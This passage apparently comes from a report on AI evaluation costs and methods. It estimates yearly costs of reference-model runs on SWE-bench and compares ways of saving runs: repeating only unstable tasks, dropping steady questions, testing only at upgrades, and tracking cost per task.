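A weekly session of 800 runs on SWE-bench Pro would cost about $36,000 a year with MiniMax-M3, and about $180,000 with a panel of five similar models. These figures exclude staff time, which may cost more when agents' environments keep breaking.

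The evaluator can save runs by repeating only the unstable tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Suppose our model has a 50% chance of passing each of 120 of our 200 tasks, and its results on the other 80 never vary, which gives the same v of 0.15. Running each unstable task four times and each steady task once takes 560 runs and gives the same error as running all 200 tasks four times, which takes 800.

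Kübler and colleagues go further and recommend dropping the steady questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a moderate temperature and found that nearly half of them never flipped. The remaining questions accounted for 86–89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Dropping steady questions works for detecting slight damage to a model, which mostly affects questions it already answered inconsistently, but it would be a mistake for detecting broken tasks. If a reference model has passed a task 40 times in a row and now fails it, that one failure is stronger evidence of a fault than several failures on a task it passes half the time.

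Evaluators can also run the reference model only when they change something. With four planned upgrades a year, running one session on the old version and one on the new each time would cost about $2,900 with MiniMax-M3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with $19,000 for weekly sessions. This schedule misses silent changes, such as a library that disappears or a hosted grader that its developer updates. Replaying known solutions and re-grading stored outputs every week can detect some of these. At Li's price for a strong grader, re-grading 800 short answers costs about $1.25, though long agent transcripts would cost more.

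Tracking the reference model's average cost per task adds almost no expense, because the evaluator already has the data. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this average typically varied by 2–8% between identical runs. A change as large as the near-doubling of token use across Qwen Code releases would therefore be obvious from a single session.
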